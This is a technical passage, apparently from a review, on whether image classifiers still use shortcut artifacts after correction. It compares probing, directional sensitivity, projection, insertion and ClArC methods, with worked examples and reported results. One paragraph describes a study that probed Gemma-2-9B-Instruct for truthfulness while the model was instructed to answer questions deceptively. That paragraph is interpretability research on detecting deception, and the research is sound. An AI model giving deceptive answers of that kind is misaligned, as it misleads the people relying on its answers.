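Even along the right direction, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an image's activations. For example, a head's output might depend on the component $u$ along the band-aid direction, with the output at 0 up to $u=1$, rising to 4 at $u=2$ and staying there. If images without a band-aid have $u=0$ and images with one have $u=3$, the directional sensitivity is zero for both, although a band-aid raises the output by 4. Taking the gradient of a probability instead of its logit can also hide an effect. In a two-class network, the derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, so at $p=0.999$ the gradient of the probability is only about a thousandth of the gradient of the logit.

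Pfau and colleagues replace the gradient with a step of finite length $\alpha$:

$$\tilde f\!\left(\mathbf a(x)+\alpha\frac{\mathbf h}{\lVert\mathbf h\rVert}\right)-\tilde f(\mathbf a(x)).$$

They compared the finite step with the gradient on microscope images of lymph nodes, after artificially raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training data. To measure the true effect, they changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is barely visible, and recorded how the prediction changed. The finite step ranked the images by sensitivity almost correctly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.85, while the gradient's ranking was no better than random, at −0.09. The finite step's advantage was smaller on pictures of clothing with artificial textures, where it ordered 64% of pairs correctly and the gradient 53%.

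How long should the step be? A natural choice is to move the component along the direction to its average value $c$ among images with the artifact, or among images without it. For a CAV of length one,

$$\mathbf a'(x)=\mathbf a(x)+\bigl(c-\mathbf h^\top\mathbf a(x)\bigr)\mathbf h .$$

ClArC uses this rule to correct networks, but it also works as a test of use.

A step of realistic length can still produce unrealistic activations, because the other components do not change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, at distance $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. In real networks, even shifts along a difference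 of means moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the later layers do not respond to the deviation, but misleading if the deviation activates a pathway that no real image activates.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a pathway that is inactive on real images can create false evidence of use. Suppose the head reads two neurons. The first is 1 on images with a band-aid and 0 on images without one, and the head gives it a weight of 0. The second is 0 on every real image, and the head gives it a weight of 1. The network does not use band-aids, because the output is 0 with or without one. Now suppose we take an image without a band-aid and replace its component along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with the component from an image with one. The activations move from $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the output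 rises from 0 to $\tfrac12$. Copying the whole representation of the band-aid image, $(1,0)$, would leave the output at 0.

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in language models by searching for the direction with the largest effect on the output. The difference of means in the example is $(1,0)$, which gives the right answer. An auditor should therefore fit the direction to the artifact, not to the effect the audit is meant to measure.

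### Projecting the direction out

Projection removes the component along the direction altogether. With a CAV of length one, this is the rule above with $c=0$:

$$\mathbf a'(x)=\mathbf a(x)-\bigl(\mathbf h^\top\mathbf a(x)\bigr)\mathbf h .$$

Deng and colleagues keep the head fixed and compare accuracy before and after projection in each group $g$:

$$\Delta\text{Acc}_g = \text{Acc}_g(\mathbf a)-\text{Acc}_g(\mathbf a').$$

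A positive value means the component raised the head's accuracy on that group, and a negative value means it lowered it. If a head uses band-aids as evidence that a lesion is benign, projection should lower accuracy on benign lesions with band-aids and raise it on malignant lesions with band-aids. These changes can cancel in the average, so they should be reported separately for each group. Deng and colleagues also report the absolute difference between two groups' accuracy changes, but this doesn't show whether the component helped or hurt.

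Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision boundary. Projecting out the artifact direction may therefore leave accuracy unchanged even if the head uses the artifact on every image, so the change in the logit is worth recording too. Projection can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the artifact. If the direction contains part of the diagnosis, projection removes that part too. Projection also sets the component along the direction to zero, which may not be a normal value. If images without a band-aid average 5 along the direction, projection shifts them all by about 5, which can change their predictions even though they have no band-aid.

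One way to check such edits is to train separate probes on the edited activations. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines two scores for this. Completeness measures how close the probe's prediction for the target property comes to the intended one. If an edit is supposed to add a band-aid and the probe then assigns a probability of 0.9 to a band-aid being present, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes predictions about other properties, such as the colour of the lesion. (Hewitt and Liang use the same term for a property of probes.) To avoid confounding, the separate probes must be trained on data in which the properties are uncorrelated.

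Canby and colleagues tested several editing methods on BERT with sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Methods that were more complete tended to be less selective, and no method was reliable at every layer. Changing a property to its opposite value was far more reliable than removing it. This favours shifting the component to a realistic value over projecting it out, although the evidence comes from a language model and a simple grammatical task. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores to compare editing methods on newer models, including Llama-3-8B.

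### Redundant copies

A network may store the same information about an artifact more than once. For example, two neurons may both be 1 when an image contains a band-aid and 0 otherwise. A probe can detect the band-aid from either neuron, so it may put all its weight on the second while the head depends only on the first. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction $(0,1)$ then leaves the output unchanged, and an auditor wrongly concludes that the network does not use band-aids.

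Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found evidence of such redundancy in BERT. They split its 768 activations for each word into two halves and estimated how much information each half carried about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. In a version fine-tuned to answer questions, the halves carried 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Together they carried 2.8, so each half added almost nothing to the other.

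Tucker and colleagues used a dropout probe, which switches off a random part of its input at each training step. Since the probe cannot depend on any one copy of the information, it learns to use all the copies, and an edit based on it changes them all. They edited the network's activations to favour one grammatical reading of ambiguous prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" and checked whether the answer followed. Edits based on ordinary probes had small or erratic effects, while edits based on dropout probes had much larger effects, revealing a use of grammar that earlier work had missed. Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting grammar, so the probe that decodes a property best is not necessarily the best for testing whether the network uses it.

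Dropout probes do not always find an effect. In two models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit moved the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. Either these models did not use grammar on the test sentences, or the edits still did not change the representation of grammar that they used.

For an artifact such as a band-aid, a pattern-CAV offers some of the same protection. It computes a separate slope for each neuron, so in the two-neuron example it is $(1,1)$, and shifting activations along it changes both copies. It cannot capture a copy that leaves the mean activations unchanged, such as the earlier code in which two neurons differ only when a band-aid is present.

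Another false negative occurs when the head combines the copies redundantly. If the output is the larger of two copies, deleting one from a band-aid image changes nothing, because the other still determines the output, but adding one to an image without a band-aid raises the output from 0 to 1. Makelov and colleagues mention a related effect in language models, where normally inactive components can take over when an edit disables another component. It is therefore worth testing both removing and adding the artifact's trace.

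### Inserting the artifact in the image

Editing the image avoids the need for a direction. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept $C$ as the average difference in output when one sets the concept to present or absent and leaves the rest of the image alone:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb E[f(x)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb E[f(x)\mid do(C=0)].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to an image rather than selecting images that already have it. The difference matters in biased data, where images with band-aids also differ from other images in their diagnoses.

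Insertion uses the activation change that the artifact actually causes. If $x'$ is the image $x$ with a band-aid added, this change is $\Delta(x)=\mathbf a(x')-\mathbf a(x)$, and the resulting change in output equals $U(x)$ exactly, including every redundant copy and every nonlinear effect. Pahde and colleagues also compute TCAV scores along $\Delta(x)$, so that the scores do not depend on a fitted CAV.

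The result depends on the quality of the edit. Pasting a timestamp is easy, but removing a car from a street scene requires a model that can fill in what was behind it. Goyal and colleagues train a generative model for such cases and warn that it can learn the correlations in its training data, for example by adding cars whenever it draws bicycles. An edit can also be too weak. Dreyer and colleagues found that a black timestamp on a dark background barely changed the activations, so the output would barely change even in a network that depends on timestamps. Finally, a zero effect does not show where the correction worked. The backbone may no longer respond to the artifact, or it may respond as before while the head no longer uses that response.

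### Relevance on the artifact region

Attribution methods divide a network's output among the pixels of an image. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer and assigns each pixel $i$ a relevance $R_i$, which is positive if the pixel supports the prediction and negative if it counts against it. With a mask $M_i$ that is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere, Dreyer and colleagues compute the artifact's share of the total:

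$$R_{\text{artifact}}=\frac{\sum_i |R_i M_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}.$$

The measure requires a mask of the artifact's region, but no direction or edited images. For a brightness shift, the mask would cover the whole image, so the share of relevance inside it would always be 1. The share is also hard to interpret without the region's area, because a band-aid covering a fifth of the image would receive a share of 0.2 if relevance were spread evenly.

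Looking at relevance maps is no substitute for computing the share. In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 50 people maps from two other attribution methods and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The share can also conflict with the results of inserting the artifact. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues corrected an EfficientNet-B0 that had learned to depend on a piece of text in skin images. Its accuracy on images with the text inserted rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the text's share of the relevance went from 63.9% to 65.6%. They suggest that the correction encouraged the network to develop other ways of classifying the lesions but did not directly penalise its use of the text. Another possible explanation is that the formula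 adds absolute values, so two letters that contribute +2 and −2 to the output count as 4 units of relevance, even though together they leave the prediction unchanged.

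## How decodability and use come apart

A model with two features per image is enough to show how a correction can stop a network from using an artifact while leaving the artifact fully decodable. It also shows how a measurement of use can give false positives or false negatives.

### A corrected head on unchanged features

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a benign lesion and $-1$ for a malignant one, and let the artifact $s$ be $+1$ if the image shows a band-aid and $-1$ if it does not. Both labels are equally common, and $y$ and $s$ agree on 90% of the images. The backbone computes

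$$\mathbf a = (c, s), \qquad c = y + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of $y$ and $s$. The core feature $c$ is an imperfect view of the diagnosis, while $s$ records the band-aid exactly.

The uncorrected head has weights $(1, 2)$, so its output is $c + 2s$, and it predicts "benign" when the output is positive. Standard training would produce these weights for a suitable amount of noise. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a lesion is benign are

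$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,c + (\ln 9)\,s ,$$

and the second coefficient is twice the first when $\sigma^2 = 2/\ln 3 \approx 1.82$. The correction changes the weights to $(1, 0)$.

| | Head $(1,2)$ | Head $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe for the band-aid | 100% | 100% |
| Change in output when a band-aid is added | 4 | 0 |
| Diagnostic accuracy where $y$ and $s$ agree | 98.7% | 77.1% |
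| Diagnostic accuracy where they disagree | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Average diagnostic accuracy on the biased data | 91.1% | 77.1% |

After the correction, the network no longer uses the band-aid at all, but the band-aid is as decodable as before. The correction also lowers average accuracy on the biased data, because the band-aid helps predict the label there.

### A false alarm

Suppose an auditor, who has to estimate the band-aid direction, fits a pattern-CAV to the biased images. The difference between the mean activations with and without a band-aid is

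$$\bigl(0.8-(-0.8),\; 1-(-1)\bigr) = (1.6,\, 2).$$

The first entry should be zero, but images with band-aids are mostly benign, so label confounding tilts the direction towards the diagnosis. Scaled to length one, this direction gives the two heads sensitivities of

$$\frac{1\cdot 1.6 + 2\cdot 2}{\sqrt{1.6^2+2^2}} \approx 2.19 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1\cdot 1.6 + 0\cdot 2}{\sqrt{1.6^2+2^2}} \approx 0.62 .$$

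The remaining sensitivity of 0.62 comes entirely from the core feature, but the auditor would conclude from it that more than a quarter of the use remains. From the TCAV score, which is 1 both before and after the correction, the auditor would conclude that nothing has changed. A corrected head with weights $(3.5, 0)$ makes the same diagnoses as one with weights $(1, 0)$, yet its sensitivity along this direction is 2.19, the same as before the correction.

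Fitting the CAV on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of $y$ and $s$ removes the false alarm. The direction becomes $(0, 2)$, and the sensitivity along its unit vector falls from 2 to 0. Fitting the CAV on images from a single class also works, and Pahde and colleagues did this in a similar two-dimensional simulation.

Even then, the TCAV score is unreliable. A sensitivity of exactly zero gives a score of 0, which by the usual reading means that band-aids consistently lower the output. With a finite sample, the average of $c$ will differ slightly by chance between the images with and without band-aids, and the sign of that difference will determine whether the score is 0 or 1.

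### An artifact that linear probes miss

A linear probe can also miss information that the network encodes. Suppose the network has two features, $r$ and $rs$, in place of $s$, where $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random for each image. The two are equal with a band-aid and opposite without one, so linear probes miss the band-aid on balanced data, as with the earlier pair of neurons. Log loss is a more reliable measure than accuracy here, because a threshold that isolates one of the four possible pairs of values classifies 75% of the images correctly.

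A nonlinear head can recover the band-aid by multiplying the two features, since $r \cdot rs = r^2 s = s$. Two rectified linear units, the standard building block of image classifiers, are enough:

$$s = \max(0,\, r+rs) + \max(0,\, -r-rs) - 1 .$$

A head that computes $s$ this way and outputs $c + 2s$ makes the same predictions as the uncorrected head, including its errors on 77% of the images where $y$ and $s$ disagree. A pattern-CAV fitted on balanced data is zero here, so it gives no direction to test, but adding a band-aid to the image changes the output by 4.

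Trained networks show a milder version of this mismatch. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output two properties of its input, one linear and the other highly nonlinear. It computed both perfectly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance in activations and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. Both were linearly decodable from that layer because the last step was linear, but an analysis that ranked features by variance would have missed the nonlinear property. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the original report of these experiments, adds that a network can represent a nonlinear property in several ways, and that a full account of the property's role would have to cover them all.

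### The four combinations

Decodability and use can therefore occur together, separately or not at all.

| | Output depends on the band-aid | Output does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **A linear probe recovers it** | Features $(c, s)$, head $(1,2)$ | Features $(c, s)$, head $(1,0)$ |
| **No linear probe recovers it** | Features $(c, r, rs)$, head that multiplies | Feature $c$ alone |

The head can use an artifact that the probe cannot decode only when the probe is weaker than the head. If no function could recover the band-aid from the representation, no head could depend on it either. In the bottom right cell, a probe trained and tested on the biased images could still beat chance because of label confounding.

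### Properties that language models encode but do not need

Researchers first tested the distinction on networks that process language. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many ordinary pairs. They then froze the networks and probed them for tense on other sentences. For one recurrent network, probe accuracy was 82.79% after past-tense training and 82.93% after ordinary training, where chance was 50%. When they probed for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural, the accuracies after the two kinds of training were also within a percentage point of each other.

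Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in the same recurrent network fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. In an artificial task, they inserted a letter at random into half of the strings, and the networks still encoded its presence well above chance. Networks with smaller representations encoded it less well.

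These experiments show that networks encode properties they do not need, but they do not show whether those properties affect the output. Ravichander and colleagues did not test whether changing the tense of a sentence changed the prediction. A network trained only on the past tense might respond unpredictably to the present. Similarly, the skin classifier that Nauta and colleagues retrained on images without patches still missed cancers when they pasted patches in.

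Amnesic probing measures use directly, by removing a property and observing what the network does without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's representation of each word, projected out the directions that the classifier used, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common value. They then passed the edited representation to the layer that predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without edits, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

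| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Words predicted correctly (%) | Same, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
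| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much accuracy fell after removal, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. In these tests, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked those words, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so the last layer may use them a little.

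The large drops at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. BERT's representation has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly everything. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. With LEACE, a linear erasure method, they removed 41 directions to erase grammatical relations, which left accuracy at 86.82%, compared with 7.05% in the first experiment. Erasing coarse parts of speech left it at 90.18%, compared with 61.92%. Removing equal numbers of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. BERT does use these properties, but much less than the first experiment implied. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. But removing too much should exaggerate use, so it is unlikely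 to explain why removing phrase boundaries had no effect.

Elazar and colleagues also assume that a network cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. The head that multiplies $r$ by $rs$ is a counterexample. The assumption is safe only if the probe can compute everything the remaining layers can.

### Mismatches in both directions in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch. An additional classification token collects information from the patches, and the network bases its prediction on that token. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple synthetic images, and it reached perfect accuracy. They measured decodability by training linear probes to predict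 the count from a single token. To measure use, they copied a token from the network's run on one image into the same position in its run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed.

In one test, the first image contained objects A and B, and the second was identical except that B was missing. Object A looked the same in both, but copying its token from the first image into the second changed the predicted count from 1 to 2 when done in the middle layers. Probes on object tokens predicted the count poorly at that depth. In the final layers, those probes were over 90% accurate, but copying the token changed nothing. Probes on the classification token were also over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

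The network's architecture partly explains this. After the last exchange of information between tokens, the object tokens can no longer affect the prediction, however much they encode. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers still write to the classification token and would overwrite a value copied into it in the middle of the network. The strong effect of the weakly decodable tokens is more surprising, but these tokens seem to carry only a rough signal. When an image had four objects and its altered version had one, copying the remaining object's token from the original into the altered version raised the prediction from 1 to 2, not to 4. The pattern held for 20 pairs of images, all tested on a single trained network.

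Where an auditor tests a network matters as much as the result. Copying the classification token in the middle layers had no effect, even though the network later used the count, because the same information was still arriving by another route.

### Transformers in 2026

Arithmetic makes it possible to write down in advance what a network might compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, at position $D$:

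$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

Three networks answered 99.83% of new problems correctly on average. A linear probe on the activations at the position of $D$ in the prompt could predict $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, as if the networks computed the formula step by step. Some of that decodability was already present before training.

Darade and Thorat tested what the output received from this position by replacing that signal with the one a different prompt would have sent. If the other prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, no answer changed. If it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of the answers switched to the other prompt's answer. The output therefore used $D$ from this position but not the quotient encoded there. The test covers only one route, but a search for a small set of connections that preserved most of the accuracy also found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ stayed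 mostly separate until they reached the output.

Whether a network appears to use decodable information can depend on the test. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order. Linear probes could partly recover the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets. Removing the depth direction or the two main distance directions did not lower accuracy. But preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

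Removing more of the distance directions did reduce accuracy, by 0.015 with eight directions and by 0.316 with sixteen, but removing random directions reduced it more in both cases. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed eight of the distance directions from the inputs to the attention calculation, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778. The network therefore needed these directions to find the matching bracket, even though removing them elsewhere had little effect. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) reports a clearer case of use in related tasks, where intervening on a decodable record of open brackets made accuracy collapse almost completely.

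In large language models, decodability and use can partly overlap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates activations as a sum of a few learned features, to rank features by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% and removing random features changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two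 groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe-only features still had far more effect than random ones, so the probe gave some information, though limited, about which features the model used.

The relationship between decodability and use also differs between models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes could decode information from two models that process both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had the intended effect. In the part of BAGEL that interprets images, intervening along a single direction or in a larger subspace had no selective effect, perhaps because the probed information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

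### From these networks to corrected classifiers

None of these networks had learned a shortcut and then been corrected. BERT's last layer may never have depended much on phrase boundaries, whereas an uncorrected skin classifier depends heavily on band-aids. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. A correction has to turn an artifact the network uses into this kind of leftover, and the studies above cannot show how often that succeeds.

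A correction that changes only the head leaves decodability at the head's input unchanged, so the question of residual encoding needs no experiment in that case. Some corrections aim for this outcome. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) trains a classifier with the strongest noise along the features that carry the shortcut, so that the classifier learns not to depend on them, but leaves them in the representation. There is also some indirect support from medical imaging. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites a study of synthetic brain scans in which networks encoded several sources of bias but did not use all of them for the main task.

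Common corrections appear to reduce a network's use of an artifact without eliminating it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared classifiers' predictions on original images with their predictions on matched images without the misleading cue. On Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%, but the measured influence of the background fell only from 0.89 to 0.61. Group DRO gave similar results, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% and an influence of 0.64. On UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects, last-layer retraining lowered the influence from 0.92 to 0.68.

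The influence score is the distance between a classifier's prediction and the cue-free prediction, divided by the same distance for the original classifier. An uncorrected classifier should therefore score exactly 1, so the reported values are better for comparing methods than for stating what fraction of the use remains. They are still some evidence that a corrected classifier can get most of the difficult images right while the background shifts its predictions. In that case the artifact is still both decodable and used, though less than before the correction.

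Wang and Lu also found that in the early layers, replacing the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image largely restored the cue-free prediction. Beyond a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and architecture, the same replacement had little effect because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. An auditor who edited only the band-aid's region in a late layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier no longer used band-aids.

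The risk that a network uses an artifact that can't be decoded depends on the layer. A ResNet-50 ends in a single linear layer. If no linear probe on that layer's input can do better than a constant guess, the mean activations with and without the artifact are equal, and so are the average outputs, although individual predictions may still change. The same probe result at an earlier layer, or before a nonlinear head such as VGG16's, doesn't guarantee equal average outputs.

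## What corrections along an artifact direction change by design

Some effects of a correction follow from how it is built, so we can work them out before running any experiment. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), for example, is a family of three methods that use the same CAV in different ways.

### Three uses of one direction

Let $\mathbf h$ be a CAV of length one at some layer of a trained network. Anders and colleagues introduced two of the methods, both of which use the rule from the tests of finite shifts to move the component along $\mathbf h$ to a fixed value:

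$$\mathbf a'(x)=\mathbf a(x)-\mathbf h\mathbf h^\top\bigl(\mathbf a(x)-\mathbf z\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbf z$ is the mean activation of a set of reference images.

Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) uses reference images with the artifact, so its edit adds the artifact to an image's activations. A-ClArC applies this edit only during fine-tuning, to images of every class, so that the artifact no longer predicts the label and the head can learn not to use it. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses reference images without the artifact. It edits the activations of every image at inference and requires no training.

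Dreyer and colleagues added Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which leaves the activations alone and changes the loss:

$$L(x)=L_{\text{class}}(x)+\lambda\,\bigl(\nabla\tilde f(\mathbf a(x))^\top\mathbf h\bigr)^2 .$$

The term in brackets is the directional sensitivity, so the loss penalizes any slope along the artifact direction, upward or downward. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A classifier with $k$ classes has $k$ logits, each with its own sensitivity $S_i$, and the penalty becomes $\bigl(\sum_i m_iS_i\bigr)^2$ with weights $m_i$. If every weight is 1, opposite effects cancel, so sensitivities of 3 and −3 add nothing to the sum. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend choosing each $m_i$ at random from −1 and 1 for every image. The cross terms then average to zero, and the expected penalty is $\sum_i S_i^2$, which is zero only if every $S_i$ is zero.

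| | A-ClArC | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | Those after the CAV's layer | None | Those after the CAV's layer |
| Probe at the CAV's layer | Same result | Same result before the edit | Same result |
| Sensitivity along the CAV | Free to change | Zero before the edit, unconstrained after it | Pushed towards zero |

### What the frozen layers settle

A-ClArC and RR-ClArC freeze every layer up to and including the CAV's layer. Without freezing, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the network may learn a new representation in which the artifact no longer lies along the CAV, which would undo the correction. Because these layers are frozen, a probe at the CAV's layer must give the same result before and after the correction, as with any correction to the head alone. If its score changes,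 the cause is the probe's own training or its data.

The artifact can be very easy to decode at such a layer. In their 2025 review, Pahde and colleagues inserted three artifacts into medical images: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp on endoscopy images, and extra brightness in chest X-rays. In a ResNet50, CAVs from all four blocks detected each artifact with an AUROC of at least 0.98. If RR-ClArC acts at one of these blocks, the AUROC at that block stays the same however well the correction works.

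The encoding of the artifact can still change in later layers. Dreyer and colleagues placed their CAVs at the last convolutional layer. In VGG16, two hidden fully connected layers follow, and a probe might find less of the artifact there after the correction. ResNet-18 has little after that point except its final linear layer, so there is almost no later layer where the encoding could change.

### Measuring P-ClArC on either side of the edit

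P-ClArC changes no weights, so in the layers before the edit the artifact is as decodable as it was in the uncorrected network. After the edit, the component along $\mathbf h$ is the same for all images, so a probe that reads only this component cannot detect the artifact. A copy of the artifact in another direction would remain.

Sensitivity also depends on where one takes the gradient. As a function of the original activations, the corrected output is $g(\mathbf a)=\tilde f(\mathbf a')$, and the chain rule gives

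$$\nabla g(\mathbf a)^\top\mathbf h=\nabla\tilde f(\mathbf a')^\top(\mathbf I-\mathbf h\mathbf h^\top)\mathbf h=0,$$

because $\mathbf h^\top\mathbf h=1$. This holds for every image and every head, even if $\mathbf h$ has nothing to do with the artifact. After the edit, the sensitivity is $\nabla\tilde f(\mathbf a')^\top\mathbf h$, which P-ClArC does not constrain. With a linear head it is exactly what it was before the correction.

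Dreyer and colleagues report nonzero sensitivities for P-ClArC, so they presumably took the gradient after the edit. For a ResNet-18 trained on skin images, the average size of the sensitivities even rose, from 8.19 to 8.75. These values describe how the head would respond if the component varied, which it no longer does. A gradient taken before the edit would not give a sensible TCAV score either, because every sensitivity would be exactly zero.

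A network that no longer responds to the artifact can still predict badly. In the earlier two-feature model, $c$ is the core feature, $s$ is 1 with a band-aid and −1 without one, and the uncorrected head outputs $c+2s$. With the correct direction, P-ClArC sets $s$ to −1 and the output becomes $c-2$. Adding a band-aid no longer changes the output, but the old head still counts the absence of a band-aid as evidence of malignancy, so it classifies 99% of malignant lesions correctly but only 23% of benign ones. Setting $s$ to 0 would give 77% for both. Anders and colleagues discuss a similar shift of the decision boundary and suggest a different reference value to reduce it. The shift matters less for a rare artifact, because the head has learned mostly from images without it.

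A-ClArC lets the head adapt, but the head may still partly use the artifact afterward. If fine-tuning sets $s$ to 1 on every image, as Dreyer and colleagues describe the method, the weight on $s$ and the head's constant offset affect the output in the same way, so training constrains only their sum. Gradient descent lowers both equally, the weight from 2 to 1 and the offset from 0 to −1, where they cancel. On real images, adding a band-aid still changes the output by 2, half as much as before. In their ImageNet experiments in feature space, Anders and colleagues instead added the artifact with a probability of 50%, which avoids this ambiguity because the head is also trained on activations without the artifact.

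### Damage to other features

P-ClArC assumes that every other concept is orthogonal to the artifact direction. If so, images without the artifact should hardly vary along it. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reactive Model Correction*, using skin images and a CAV for light reflections. Images without reflections varied considerably along the CAV, and those with pale skin or white patches scored high on it. Resetting the component along the CAV therefore also removes information about the skin.

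Correcting along an artifact direction can greatly reduce accuracy on images without the artifact. When Bareeva and colleagues used P-ClArC against three natural artifacts (band-aids, skin markers and reflections), accuracy on such images fell from 83.3% to 61.0% for ResNet-18 and from 85.3% to 51.5% for EfficientNet-B0. They then applied the edit only when the network predicted a class associated with an artifact and a detector found that artifact in the image. This brought accuracy back to 83.0% and 84.4%. Their method requires the artifact to remain decodable so that the detector can find it.

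Conditional editing does not protect the images that trigger it. For EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on images with an artifact fell from 83.9% to 58.9%. Some loss is expected because these artifacts usually point to the correct label, but the edit may also have removed useful features. A more direct remedy is to improve the CAV. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), a VGG16 model learned to associate a timestamp with blonde hair. P-ClArC performed well on images with and without the timestamp when it used a CAV made orthogonal to those of other concepts.

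### Accuracy against sensitivity

Dreyer and colleagues compared the three methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. They brightened hand X-rays of one age group, hid a message in the least significant bits of melanoma images, and put a timestamp on half of the ImageNet photographs of tench, a fish. They also used a shortcut already present in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which people with visible collars are less often blonde. They fine-tuned every network for ten epochs, including an uncorrected one for comparison.

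They also tested Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalises the gradient with respect to pixels in the artifact's region. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Sensitivity is the mean absolute value, in the same scaled units for all rows, and relevance is the timestamp's share of total relevance.

| | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, timestamp on every image (%) | TCAV score | Sensitivity | Relevance (%) |
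|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 66.7 | 52.9 | 1.00 | 4.35 | 13.4 |
| RRR | 66.4 | 59.1 | 0.08 | 2.07 | 7.1 |
| P-ClArC | 67.0 | 61.7 | 0.80 | 1.93 | 13.5 |
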